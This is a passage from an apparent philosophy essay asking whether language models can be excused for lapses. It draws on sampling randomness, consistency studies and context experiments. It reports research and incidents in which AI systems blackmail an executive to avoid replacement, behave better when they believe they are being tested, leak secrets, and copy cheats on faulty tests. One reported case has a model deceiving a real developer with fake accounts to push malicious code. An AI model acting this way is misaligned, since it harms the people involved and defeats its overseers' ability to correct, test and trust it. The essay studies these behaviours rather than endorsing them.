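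The case against resenting the robot is that people who resent someone usually want that person to feel sorry. The robot could admit what it had done, pay for the bystander's treatment and take the longer route from then on, but it couldn't feel guilt. It would be like Jack, Russell's man with no moral feelings. Philosophers who disagree about Jack will disagree about the robot for the same reasons, so its lack of feelings won't settle the matter. Some responses would clearly be pointless, though, such as praise meant to make the agent happy, which Semler mentions.

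### What exactly would be exempt

People who say that "the model" is or isn't exempt could mean the trained network, a single conversation, or the character the customer seems to be talking to. Suppose a thousand customers ask about late coats in the same words and about a hundred get the answer "Yes". Whether anything has behaved erratically depends on which of those three things "the model" refers to.

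The trained network computed nearly the same probabilities every time, so the inconsistency belongs to the network and the sampling software together, not to the network alone. The network is what the developer tests and retrains, and it is causally responsible for giving "Yes" a probability as high as 10%. But it can also produce the words of a saint or a swindler, depending on the text it receives, so if it had a will, it would be hard to say what that will was.

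A single conversation usually isn't erratic either. Each of the hundred customers may have dealt with a polite assistant that said "Yes" and stood by it throughout. The inconsistency shows up only when someone compares their conversations with the other nine hundred. Todd's version of the rollback story resembles this more closely than van Inwagen's, because it replaces repetitions in time with 10,000 separate cases in different places. A conversation does matter for responsibility in one way. Its text contains the policy, the complaint and the earlier replies, so a model can admit and correct an error there, although once the conversation ends there is nothing left to forgive or to hold to a promise.

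Customers thank the character or get angry with it. The developer's training and the shop's instructions give it a name, a manner and some apparent values. It can have a reputation because it appears in many conversations. It is the only one of the three for which "it wasn't itself" makes much sense, because a hidden instruction can replace the usual character while the network stays the same.

The Ohio court's reasoning about Robin Grimsley and Jennifer would make the network answerable for everything any of its characters did. Kennett and Matthews's test, whether decisions made in one state can govern conduct in another, supports the opposite conclusion, because a network's decisions can't do this unless somebody changes the text or retrains the network. A character that apologises to one customer and then makes the same false promise to the next hasn't gone back on its word in the way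 a person would have.

People already distinguish between levels when they blame organisations. Smith and Vickers discuss Deborah Tollefsen's argument that the public blames tobacco companies themselves, and not only their chief executives, for lying about cigarettes, and that this can be appropriate because a group can deliberate as a group. A company also has files, meetings and staff that carry a decision from one office to another, and so does the shop. A clerk at the shop can read the hundred wrong replies, honour the refunds and change the instructions before the next customer writes. The network, the conversation and the character can't do this on their own.

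## Experiments that give a model the same request many times

Van Inwagen had to imagine God replaying Alice's choice, but an engineer can send a model the same letter a thousand times and count the wrong answers. To draw conclusions about the model from that count, the engineer needs to know how the software produces each answer, because the failure rate depends partly on a setting that someone chose.

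### How the software draws an answer

The network computes a score for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a rule called softmax. It divides each score by the temperature, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each result, and then divides each of the numbers this gives by their total. Suppose there are only two options, and the right one has a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 0. The chance of drawing the wrong one is:

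- at temperature 1, 1 ÷ (e² + 1), or about 11.9%
- at temperature 0.5, 1 ÷ (e⁴ + 1), or about 1.8%
- at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top option, zero

Halving the sampling temperature squares the odds, so a model that refuses the late coat nine times in ten would refuse it 81 times in 82, with no change to the network.

Whoever sets the temperature therefore partly determines how often the model lapses. With the newer models that don't let users change the temperature, the developer sets it, not the shop. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, setting a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 has no effect and produces no warning. A manager who set it to 0 could honestly but mistakenly believe that he had made the shop's replies more consistent.

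A lower temperature helps only if the right answer has the higher score. If the two scores were swapped, the model would be wrong 88.1% of the time at temperature 1, 98.2% at 0.5 and every time at 0. So lowering the temperature removes slips like Anna's but makes mistakes like Bert's completely regular.

### Different answers at temperature 0

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test of how much answers still vary at temperature 0. The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 went on to say that he was born in "Queens, New York" and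 8 said "New York City". This first difference wasn't an error, because Queens is part of New York City and both versions were true.

The differences begin with rounding, which makes the order of additions matter. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the order varies mainly because a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. A customer can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had thought the order varied because the parallel parts of a chip finish at unpredictable times.

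When the company rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new code made the server slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements to the new code.

### How often models disagree with themselves

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 of these posts to four models, three times each, at a temperature of 0.4. The models chose from five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four, did so for 86.6%. Pairs of different models agreed less often,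 on about 71% of posts on average.

Models can also be consistent over several weeks. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a Claude Haiku model gave the same answers to identical moral questions 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. A third model, Luna, changed about one answer in seven within two weeks. Its average stance hardly moved, though, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so the average alone would have made Luna look very steady.

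Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models directly about responsibility, using stories in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that can damage the kidneys. Nineteen configurations of twelve models rated that patient's responsibility in ten separate sessions for each version of the story, at temperature 1. Depending on the question, the median configuration gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of sessions. These ratings look less consistent than the Reddit verdicts, but here a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a different answer. The paper compares these figures with chance rates of 14% and 20%, which are a little too low and so favor the models, because the most common of ten random ratings will usually come up three or four times.

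Inconsistency matters more when a request is dangerous. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A separate model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or fully complied. The judgements of the five replies differed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0, depending on the model, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from inconsistency in the judging model. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

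Many of these changes involved borderline cases. In Larsen's tests, responses to requests about copyright were by far the least stable, while responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also think that the posts on which a model changed its verdict had several plausible verdicts. If either answer is defensible, a model that gives both has been inconsistent, but it is hard to say which answer was the lapse.

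### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Agents that carry out long tasks on a computer are much less consistent, and their failures are usually easier to recognize. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that an agent running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of a set of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks.

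Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Some tasks were customer-service requests, including refunds, and the most common breach of the rules was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Their consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in all five scores 1. Scores were modest even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, so random sampling can't explain the inconsistency of those models.

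Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether removing the randomness would help. They ran three smaller models at temperature 0, with code that also removed the effect of batch size. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. One possible reason for the drop is that a model whose most likely next step is a bad one will now take that step every time. Some of the inconsistency also came from unclear instructions. When the researchers spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

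GPT-5's failures weren't spread evenly over the tasks either. Before the instructions were made clearer, it succeeded in 57.6% of single attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have completed about 19% of them three times in a row (0.576³ ≈ 0.191). It actually completed 45.4%, which means it nearly always succeeded at some tasks and nearly always failed at others. An agent's overall failure rate can therefore combine random lapses like Anna's with regular ones like Bert's.

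Hägele and colleagues separate the two by dividing error into squared bias and variance. The simplest version of the sum counts a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1. If a model gives the wrong answer with probability p, its average error is p, which is the sum of p² for bias and p(1 − p) for variance. For two letters to the shop, this gives:

- a late coat, wrong 10% of the time: 0.10 = 0.01 + 0.09, so 90% of the error is random
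- a letter on which the model is wrong 90% of the time: 0.90 = 0.81 + 0.09, so 10% of the error is random

The random share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also larger in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation.

Averaging several answers reduces the variance but not the bias. The shop could ask its model five times and send the majority answer. This would cut the error rate for the late coat from 10% to 0.9%, but raise it for the other letter from 90% to 99%. Voting is also much less useful for an agent that acts as it goes, because the agent can't always undo its first attempt before making the second.

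### A small lapse rate over many requests

Suppose the shop reduces its model's lapse rate to 2%. Over 100 independent requests, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A lapse becomes more likely than not after 35 requests.

It matters whether the lapses are independent. If the 2% came from a server fault that ruined every reply on one day in fifty, a day with 100 requests would have only a 2% chance of containing a lapse, but on a bad day all 100 customers would get a wrong answer. The long-run rate would be the same, but the shop would need a different remedy.

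A lapse rate of 2% is also easy to miss in testing. Five runs of the same request will show no failure about 90% of the time. Even a model with a lapse rate of 3% would complete 100 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Studies that repeat each request three, five or ten times are better at finding models that fail often than models that fail rarely. Safety engineers sometimes demand far lower rates than any of these experiments could confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation authority's target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

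### Accident, slip or seizure

A model's rare bad answer to a request it usually gets right could be compared to an accident, a slip or a brief seizure.

The seizure is the least convincing of these. During a seizure, a driver's knowledge of the road has no influence on what his hands do. When the software draws "Yes" for the late coat, the shop's policy has still influenced the draw by making "Yes" unlikely. The model then writes a fluent and relevant but wrong reply. A seizure also spoils everything the driver does while it lasts, whereas one customer's bad draw has no effect on the next customer's. The server fault that ruins a whole day's replies is much more like a seizure.

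Some of the differences between responses at temperature 0 can be called accidents, because other customers' requests interfere with the choice between two tokens. At temperature 1, nothing interferes in this way, since the software picks tokens at random according to the probabilities the network supplied.

A bad response sampled at temperature 1 is most like a slip. Sripada's Fei made four errors in a thousand trials although she was able to get them right and was trying to, and Amaya's absent-minded diner walked to the salad bar instead of ordering a milkshake. In all three cases, an agent that can do a task and normally does it gets it wrong under ordinary conditions. But the diner wanted a milkshake, and Keshet would deny that a model wants or intends anything.

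If a model can have an excuse at all, repeated runs provide unusually strong evidence for it. An engineer can give the model the same request 100 times, whereas a sergeant whose soldier turns left on the order "Right turn" can judge him only by what he did on other occasions. If the model answers correctly 98 times, that is good evidence that it can apply the policy and has no settled tendency to ignore it. The model also had no way to prevent the random draws that produced the wrong answers.

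One objection is that a lapse is not an accident if someone knew how often it happened and could have made it rarer. The shop could have chosen a lower temperature or paid for five answers instead of one, and by the end of a busy day it could be almost sure that some customer had received a false promise. Hägele and colleagues compare random failures to industrial accidents, and people often blame a factory's owners for accidents that better machine guards would have prevented. The fault may lie in an earlier decision, as with Decina.

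This objection seems right about the people who run the model, but it doesn't count against the model, which chose neither its temperature nor its job. Even for the shop, knowing the error rate doesn't prove fault. Every human clerk makes some mistakes, and a manager who knows this isn't to blame for each of them. Lowering a model's error rate can also cost money or make the model worse, as happened with Qwen. The shop has to justify accepting that particular rate for that particular work. A 2% rate may be acceptable for coats if the shop honours the mistaken promises, but it would be indefensible for drug doses if a cheap second check would catch most of the errors.

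### Failures that every run shares

Repeating a request can't reveal a failure that occurs every time. In another part of their study, Hosseini and colleagues asked models which patient should get a kidney. In the earlier human study they adapted, 67.6% of people chose the patient without a harmful habit. Most model configurations chose to decide at random in nearly every session. If the researchers had only compared the sessions with each other, they would have seen that the models were consistent, but not that most people disagreed with them.

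The comparison with people doesn't show who was right, either. The models also rated it unfair to decide based on the patient's habit, and the researchers point out that there is no consensus on whether doctors should do so. Deciding whether the models' answer was a failure requires a moral argument.

A consistency score has the same limitation. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives a score of 1 both to an agent that fails all five runs and to one that succeeds in all five. They warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals its user does not share. At temperature 0, with the batch effect removed, every run produces the same text, so repeating the request adds no information.

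Many such tests would not detect Bert's problem. Even giving him a thousand copies of a letter that mentions a lawyer would show only that he always fails on that letter. Somebody would have to change the letter to find out why.

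## Experiments that change the context of a request

By changing the letter, an engineer can separate a model's chance failures from the ones that something in the text sets off.

Suppose half of the customers who want to return a late coat type a plain question, and the other half paste in their receipt as well. The receipt only repeats the date of purchase, which every customer has already given, so it shouldn't affect the answer. But the model wrongly says "Yes" to 2% of the plain questions and to 42% of the questions with a receipt. It therefore fails 22% of the time overall, and because each reply is either right or wrong, the total variance is 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.1716. That total has two parts:

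- the variance within contexts, which is the average of 0.02 × 0.98 and 0.42 × 0.58, or 0.1316
- the variance between contexts, which is the average squared distance of the two failure rates from 22%, or 0.20² = 0.04

The variance within contexts is sampling variance, and the variance between them measures context sensitivity. A receipt makes failure 21 times as likely, yet context sensitivity accounts for less than a quarter of the total variance, because a model that fails on 42% of letters is still very unpredictable on any one letter. An engineer who looked only at these shares of the variance might wrongly conclude that receipts hardly matter.

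All of Anna's variance is within contexts. Bert, who fails on the five letters in a hundred that mention a lawyer, has a total variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, all of it between contexts. But the split only covers contexts that somebody thought to compare. If nobody at the shop had noticed the receipts, the whole 0.1716 would have looked like chance.

Variance between contexts can arise for good or bad reasons. Suppose the second group of customers, instead of pasting in a receipt, had explained that they were in hospital when the thirty days ran out. A model that said "Yes" to 42% of them would be responding to a reason that might also persuade a sympathetic clerk, and the shop might not even call those replies failures. The variance would be the same as before, so somebody has to decide whether a change in the text is a moral reason for a different answer or is irrelevant to it.

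### Changes that carry a moral reason

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested the model Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. They then added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level. They traced much of the drop to a single "feature", a pattern of activity inside the network that they associate with refusing requests. This feature reduced the model's attention to the correct answer, and suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%.

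A user's intention to do harm is relevant to whether a model should help. A good clerk who suspected a customer of planning a fraud would decline to answer, but this model often gave a wrong answer as if it were right. The model should be criticized for responding badly to a good reason, but it would be odd to treat its bad response as evidence that it couldn't respond to the reason.

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency can be justified and even desirable under each. They would let a model depart from consistency when it has a recognisable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason transparent. They also call recent benchmarks misguided for treating consistency as good without qualification.

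On this view, the shop's model could accept late coats from customers who had been in hospital, provided it said why. The manager might disagree and tell it to stop, but he would know its reason. However, this defends only the difference between the two groups. If 42 of a hundred customers with the same hospital story get a refund and 58 don't, there is no reason for treating the 42 differently from the 58. In the worked example, the defence could justify the 0.04 between groups but not the 0.1316 within them. A lottery is sometimes fair, and most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested openly proposed one for the kidney. The shop's model, however, tells each customer that the policy requires the answer it happened to draw.

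A model's stated reason may also have had nothing to do with its verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, although reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. Thirty-three asked the models for reasons, but none investigated whether the verdicts depended on those reasons.

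Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable, which is what people in a diverse society expect of each other. A reasonable agent in their sense:

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range
- can justify them with adequate reasons
- is consistent across morally similar situations
- makes reasonable mistakes

Their demand for consistency can be reconciled with the ICML paper because it applies only to morally similar situations, and a stay in hospital arguably makes one late coat different from another. The risk is that a model, like a person, can find a relevant difference between any two cases after deciding them. The shop could guard against this by asking the model which circumstances justify an exception before it sees the letters. If the model listed illness and then refused a customer who had spent the month nursing her husband, it would have to explain why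 her case was different or admit the mistake.

Snoswell and colleagues value reasonable mistakes partly because other people can anticipate them and take precautions. But people can also anticipate unreasonable mistakes. The manager knows exactly which letters Bert will get wrong, even though the way Bert handles them has no merit.

### Changes that should make no difference

Of the 69 papers in that survey, 45 dealt with how the wording or presentation of a case affects the answer. Researchers varied the order of the questions, for example, or compared a long description with a short one. The simplest such test reverses the question. Someone who answers "No" to "Should the shop take this coat back?" should answer "Yes" to "Should the shop refuse this coat?" Cheung, Maier and Lieder, whose 2025 study Keshet cites, found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas,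 so rewording the question this way could change a model's advice without any moral reason, since the dilemma was the same.

Effects of this kind are easy to overestimate because verdicts also change when the wording stays the same. In three identical runs, DeepSeek V3 gave inconsistent verdicts on 13.4% of the Reddit quarrels in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. If most of those were two-to-one splits, any two runs would disagree on about 9% of the posts. An experiment that reworded each post once and changed 9% of the verdicts would therefore show no effect of wording. A fair test needs several runs of each version.

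The clearest example of an irrelevant trigger is a name. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 into a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name, which has no bearing on whether the sabotage is wrong. The model misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, and significantly more often when it had a different, randomly chosen name.

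Their explanation is that safety training had shaped a particular character, called Claude, and that the model partly dropped this character when it had another name. It then relied on what it had learned about AIs from the rest of its training text, including a lot of science fiction. In a related result from later work, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

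The plea "It wasn't itself" fits this case better than most, since the model has a recognizable usual character and had departed from it. Strawson's second reason for accepting the plea, that we normally deal with a person under normal stresses, fits less well. It is ordinary for a shop to call its assistant Max, and if most shops did this, most customers would meet the model under the conditions in which it was "not itself".

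### Threats, goals and the thought of being tested

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in the role of an AI that managed a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction, and they usually ran each version 100 times.

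Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of runs when it faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals, and in 86% when it faced only the threat. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero when the researchers removed the conflict of goals. With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone. The high rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this at a real company, because the researchers deliberately removed honest alternatives and reworked the text to make blackmail more likely. The results are much better evidence that the misconduct depended on the situation.

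The model's conduct also depended on what it had been told to value. In a second scenario, Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to leak secret documents to a rival company. It did so in 84% of runs when it was given individual autonomy as its goal, and in 2% when it was instructed to put ethical principles first.

Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. If we can trust what they wrote, they were receptive to the reason against blackmail without being reactive to it. But they were still partly reactive. Adding direct instructions not to endanger people, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4 from 96% to 37%, and leaks from 96% to 75%. The model had some ability to refrain from blackmail, since the instructions stopped it in most runs. The smaller drop in leaks suggests that this ability was weaker for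 leaking.

In another test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it said the situation was real in 21.4%, said it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and didn't commit itself in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

That looks like a fault of Viktor's kind, since he too would behave better if he knew his employer was recording his calls. But Viktor's employer could choose which calls to record, whereas here the runs were grouped by what the model said about its situation. Something else in a run might have led the model both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail. As Anthropic admits, a model's stated reasoning may also differ from what produced its behaviour. A researcher gets stronger evidence by telling the model which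 situation it is in, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it replayed a real incident.

Other models may not show the same difference. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a fictional experiment about as often when it mentioned that it might be in a test as when it didn't. However, they had only twenty runs to compare.

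The experiments also distinguish models that fail to notice a harm from models that notice it and carry on. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 worked for a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In one run, it saw that the notice he wanted to send would mislead his investors and refused to send it. In another, it sent the notice without mentioning any problem. The second run resembles a lapse of attention, which Austin would have placed at the stage of appreciating a situation. The refusal in the first run makes it hard to argue that the model could not see the problem. It also weakens the excuse of inattention, since the facts were there to be noticed and one would expect more care with other people's money than with the snail in Austin's example.

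### Following a bad example

The largest experiments on context concern agents that can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with tests to check their code. One test in each problem was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past it, but an agent could stay honest by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

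The same model, with the same rule in its instructions, was almost always honest in one setting and almost always dishonest in the other. If those two kinds of record were equally common, the difference between them would account for about four-fifths of the variance, far more than with the receipts.

Unlike a name, a teammate's accepted cheat gives an agent some reason to think that the people in charge allow cheating, and it shows how to cheat successfully. Vaid considers both explanations. If the agents took the label as permission, they might have the excuse that they misunderstood the rules. Labels in the shared record did affect copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when one added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the instructions still forbade the cheat, and telling agents running on GPT-4.1 that the record merely described what teammates had done reduced cheating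 only from 86% to 80%. If the agents had simply misunderstood the rules, that clarification should have reduced cheating more.

The other explanation creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to blame the agents. Perhaps those working alone were honest only because they hadn't thought of a way to cheat, in which case their good record says little about their self-control. Vaid's results partly answer this. When single agents saw a working cheat as a bare piece of code, 12 of 60 used it, up from 4 of 60 without it. The other 48 knew how to cheat and didn't. (Adding that the code came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference here, which is awkward for the idea that acceptance works as permission.)

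The agents also responded to reasons to be honest. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one teammate did so and nobody objected. The number fell to 12 after an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. The warnings worked less well once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated in that case. Even so, an agent whose conduct changes this much when reminded of the rule is still able to follow it.

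So if these agents are answerable for anything, following the example looks like a fault. People who go along with a dishonest office are in a similar position, and Brink would not exempt them just because the setting influenced them. Other agents also did better in the same position. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an incident in which a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Most of the agents still didn't cheat. Neither result proves that the agents who did cheat could have refrained, but both show that the situation doesn't make honesty impossible.

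The influence was also mostly confined to the text in front of the agent. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Unlike a person who picks up a dishonest habit at work and takes it home, these agents mostly lost the habit when the conversation ended, so there would be little point in treating an agent in a new conversation as guilty of what happened in an earlier one.

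Training can produce a sensitivity that is harder to classify. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, report that training by reward can make a model chase a visible payoff, such as a balance or a score, in unfamiliar kinds of task, even at the expense of the task itself. They call such a model "addicted". Brink and Nelkin would ask whether ordinary reasons still have any effect on an addict, and the same question is the right one for the model. If a warning or a clear instruction brought the model back to its task, it would be at fault in the way Viktor is. If only hiding the score helped, the case for an incapacity, at least when a score is visible, would be much stronger.

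### How far good conduct carries over

A model that behaves well in the situations its developer tested may have a general ability to act on moral reasons, or it may have learned only what to do in those situations. Kutasov and colleagues compared these possibilities by varying the training. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining an opportunity for misconduct, in scenarios much like the test scenarios. Its rate of misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

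The researchers then trained the model to give thoughtful advice to users facing dilemmas of their own. This reduced misconduct as much as the larger set had, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had been trained on scenarios resembling the tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

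The general problem may remain even when one method succeeds. Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings affect what we can infer from a clean record. Tom's forty kept promises were decent evidence of a general power because they covered many sorts of occasion. A hundred good replies to similar scenarios are much weaker evidence, since a model could produce them after learning to handle only that sort of scenario. When practice at giving advice improves a model's own conduct, it is more plausible that the reasons are having some effect, because the examples never showed the model what to do in the tests. The researchers aren't sure why some of their methods work, and they say that any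 stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well as the ones they wrote.

Narrow training also makes failures outside its range less surprising and perhaps easier to excuse. A clerk who has only practised handling complaints about coats may be unable to handle one about a faulty heater, and an employer who gave him no other training is in a poor position to blame him.

### Exemption for some contexts only

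Failures triggered by irrelevant wording are a stronger ground for exemption than failures that follow a threat, a goal or a bad example. If a model blackmails somebody to avoid replacement, we can at least identify what it should have given less weight to. But there is no temptation to resist when a receipt changes the model's answer from "No" to "Yes", and the pattern makes no sense as a response to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza would exempt an agent whose pattern of recognizing reasons was unintelligible in that way.

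But an irrelevant influence isn't enough by itself, as Brink argued about the late seminary students. One also has to give the agent some help, like Clara's checklist, and see whether it can correct for the influence. The engineer could add a sentence to the model's instructions saying that a receipt doesn't extend the thirty-day limit. If the failure rate on letters with receipts then fell from 42% to 3%, the model was able to apply the policy to them and only needed a reminder. If the rate stayed around 40% however the engineer explained the rule, it would be reasonable to say that the model can't reliably apply the policy to these letters.

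Even then, the exemption should cover only the letters with receipts. The model gets 98% of the plain questions right, and the receipts give no reason to doubt that. The shop can send letters with receipts to a human clerk and still expect correct answers to the rest, as the manager would with Bert if a colleague took over his letters about lawyers. The model would have a standing exemption from Wallace's demands, but one limited to these letters, just as a clumsy friend might be excused only from carrying the tray.

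As with any narrow incapacity, the engineer must be able to identify the range without already knowing which letters the model gets wrong. Suppose she checks a hundred irrelevant features, such as whether the coat is navy or the customer's name begins with M, and counts a feature as important if chance alone would produce so large a difference in error rate only one time in twenty. About five of the hundred will pass even if none has any effect, so she should retest those that pass on new letters. If the difference appears again, the range is a real gap in the model's abilities, and if it disappears, it was only sampling variance.

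Local exemptions can also accumulate. A person has a limited number of blind spots, which colleagues learn over time, but a model may meet wordings that nobody has tried before. The engineer may find that receipts confuse the model, then capital letters, then messages sent from a phone, and that reminders don't help with any of them. If each new search finds another such problem, the shop will eventually exempt the model from most of its work. It then makes more sense to identify the contexts in which the model is reliable and expect nothing of it elsewhere.

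## Real incidents and how people assign blame for them

The models in those experiments harmed fictional executives and customers. In July 2026, a model tried to deceive a real stranger, and its testers, its developer and the press had to decide how to describe what it had done.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models access to the real internet and switched off some of their safety filters. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by the permitted routes, it turned to a piece of software on a public website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. The software belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's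 incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it.

An outsider read the code and warned that it was malicious. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model answered with messages meant to make its change look safe. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake", pretended to correct them and tried to add the malicious code again. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also told the developer "I don't think your warning is fair". The developer never accepted the change, and AISI found no real-world harm.

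Mythos 5 behaved like this in only some of its runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. The other 34 runs may not show that the model could restrain itself. When AISI later put it through simulated exercises and it stopped short of an attack, the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Ruth could likewise infer less from Tom's forty kept promises if he had kept them only because he had nothing else to do.

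### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why the model had carried on. They restarted the task from just before it submitted the malicious code, this time with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. The model worked from a written summary of what it had done so far. The researchers inserted up to sixteen statements into this summary, suggesting or stating outright that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. In separate runs, they asked the model about the attack instead of letting it continue.

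With about four added statements, the model started to answer more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. Its conduct did not change. Even with all sixteen statements, it went on with the attack in every one of 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as well as attempting one.)

The most natural reading is that the model recognised a reason and didn't act on it. Fischer and Ravizza would call this receptivity without reactivity. People who do this are the usual targets of resentment. Someone who admits that a trick will hurt a stranger and plays it anyway can't plead ignorance.

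The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they found concerning. (With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.) But the model was usually able to break off, even at that late stage. Fred would leave his house only for a fire, whereas the model broke off in response to an instruction, which is about the most ordinary reason a model receives.

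The harm to the developer made no visible difference. An agent that stops when told to, but not because somebody will get hurt, has the power to obey, as a trained dog does. Wallace requires the power to govern one's conduct by moral reasons, and nothing in these replays suggests that Mythos 5 could use that power in the middle of this task.

### Whether the model knew what it was doing

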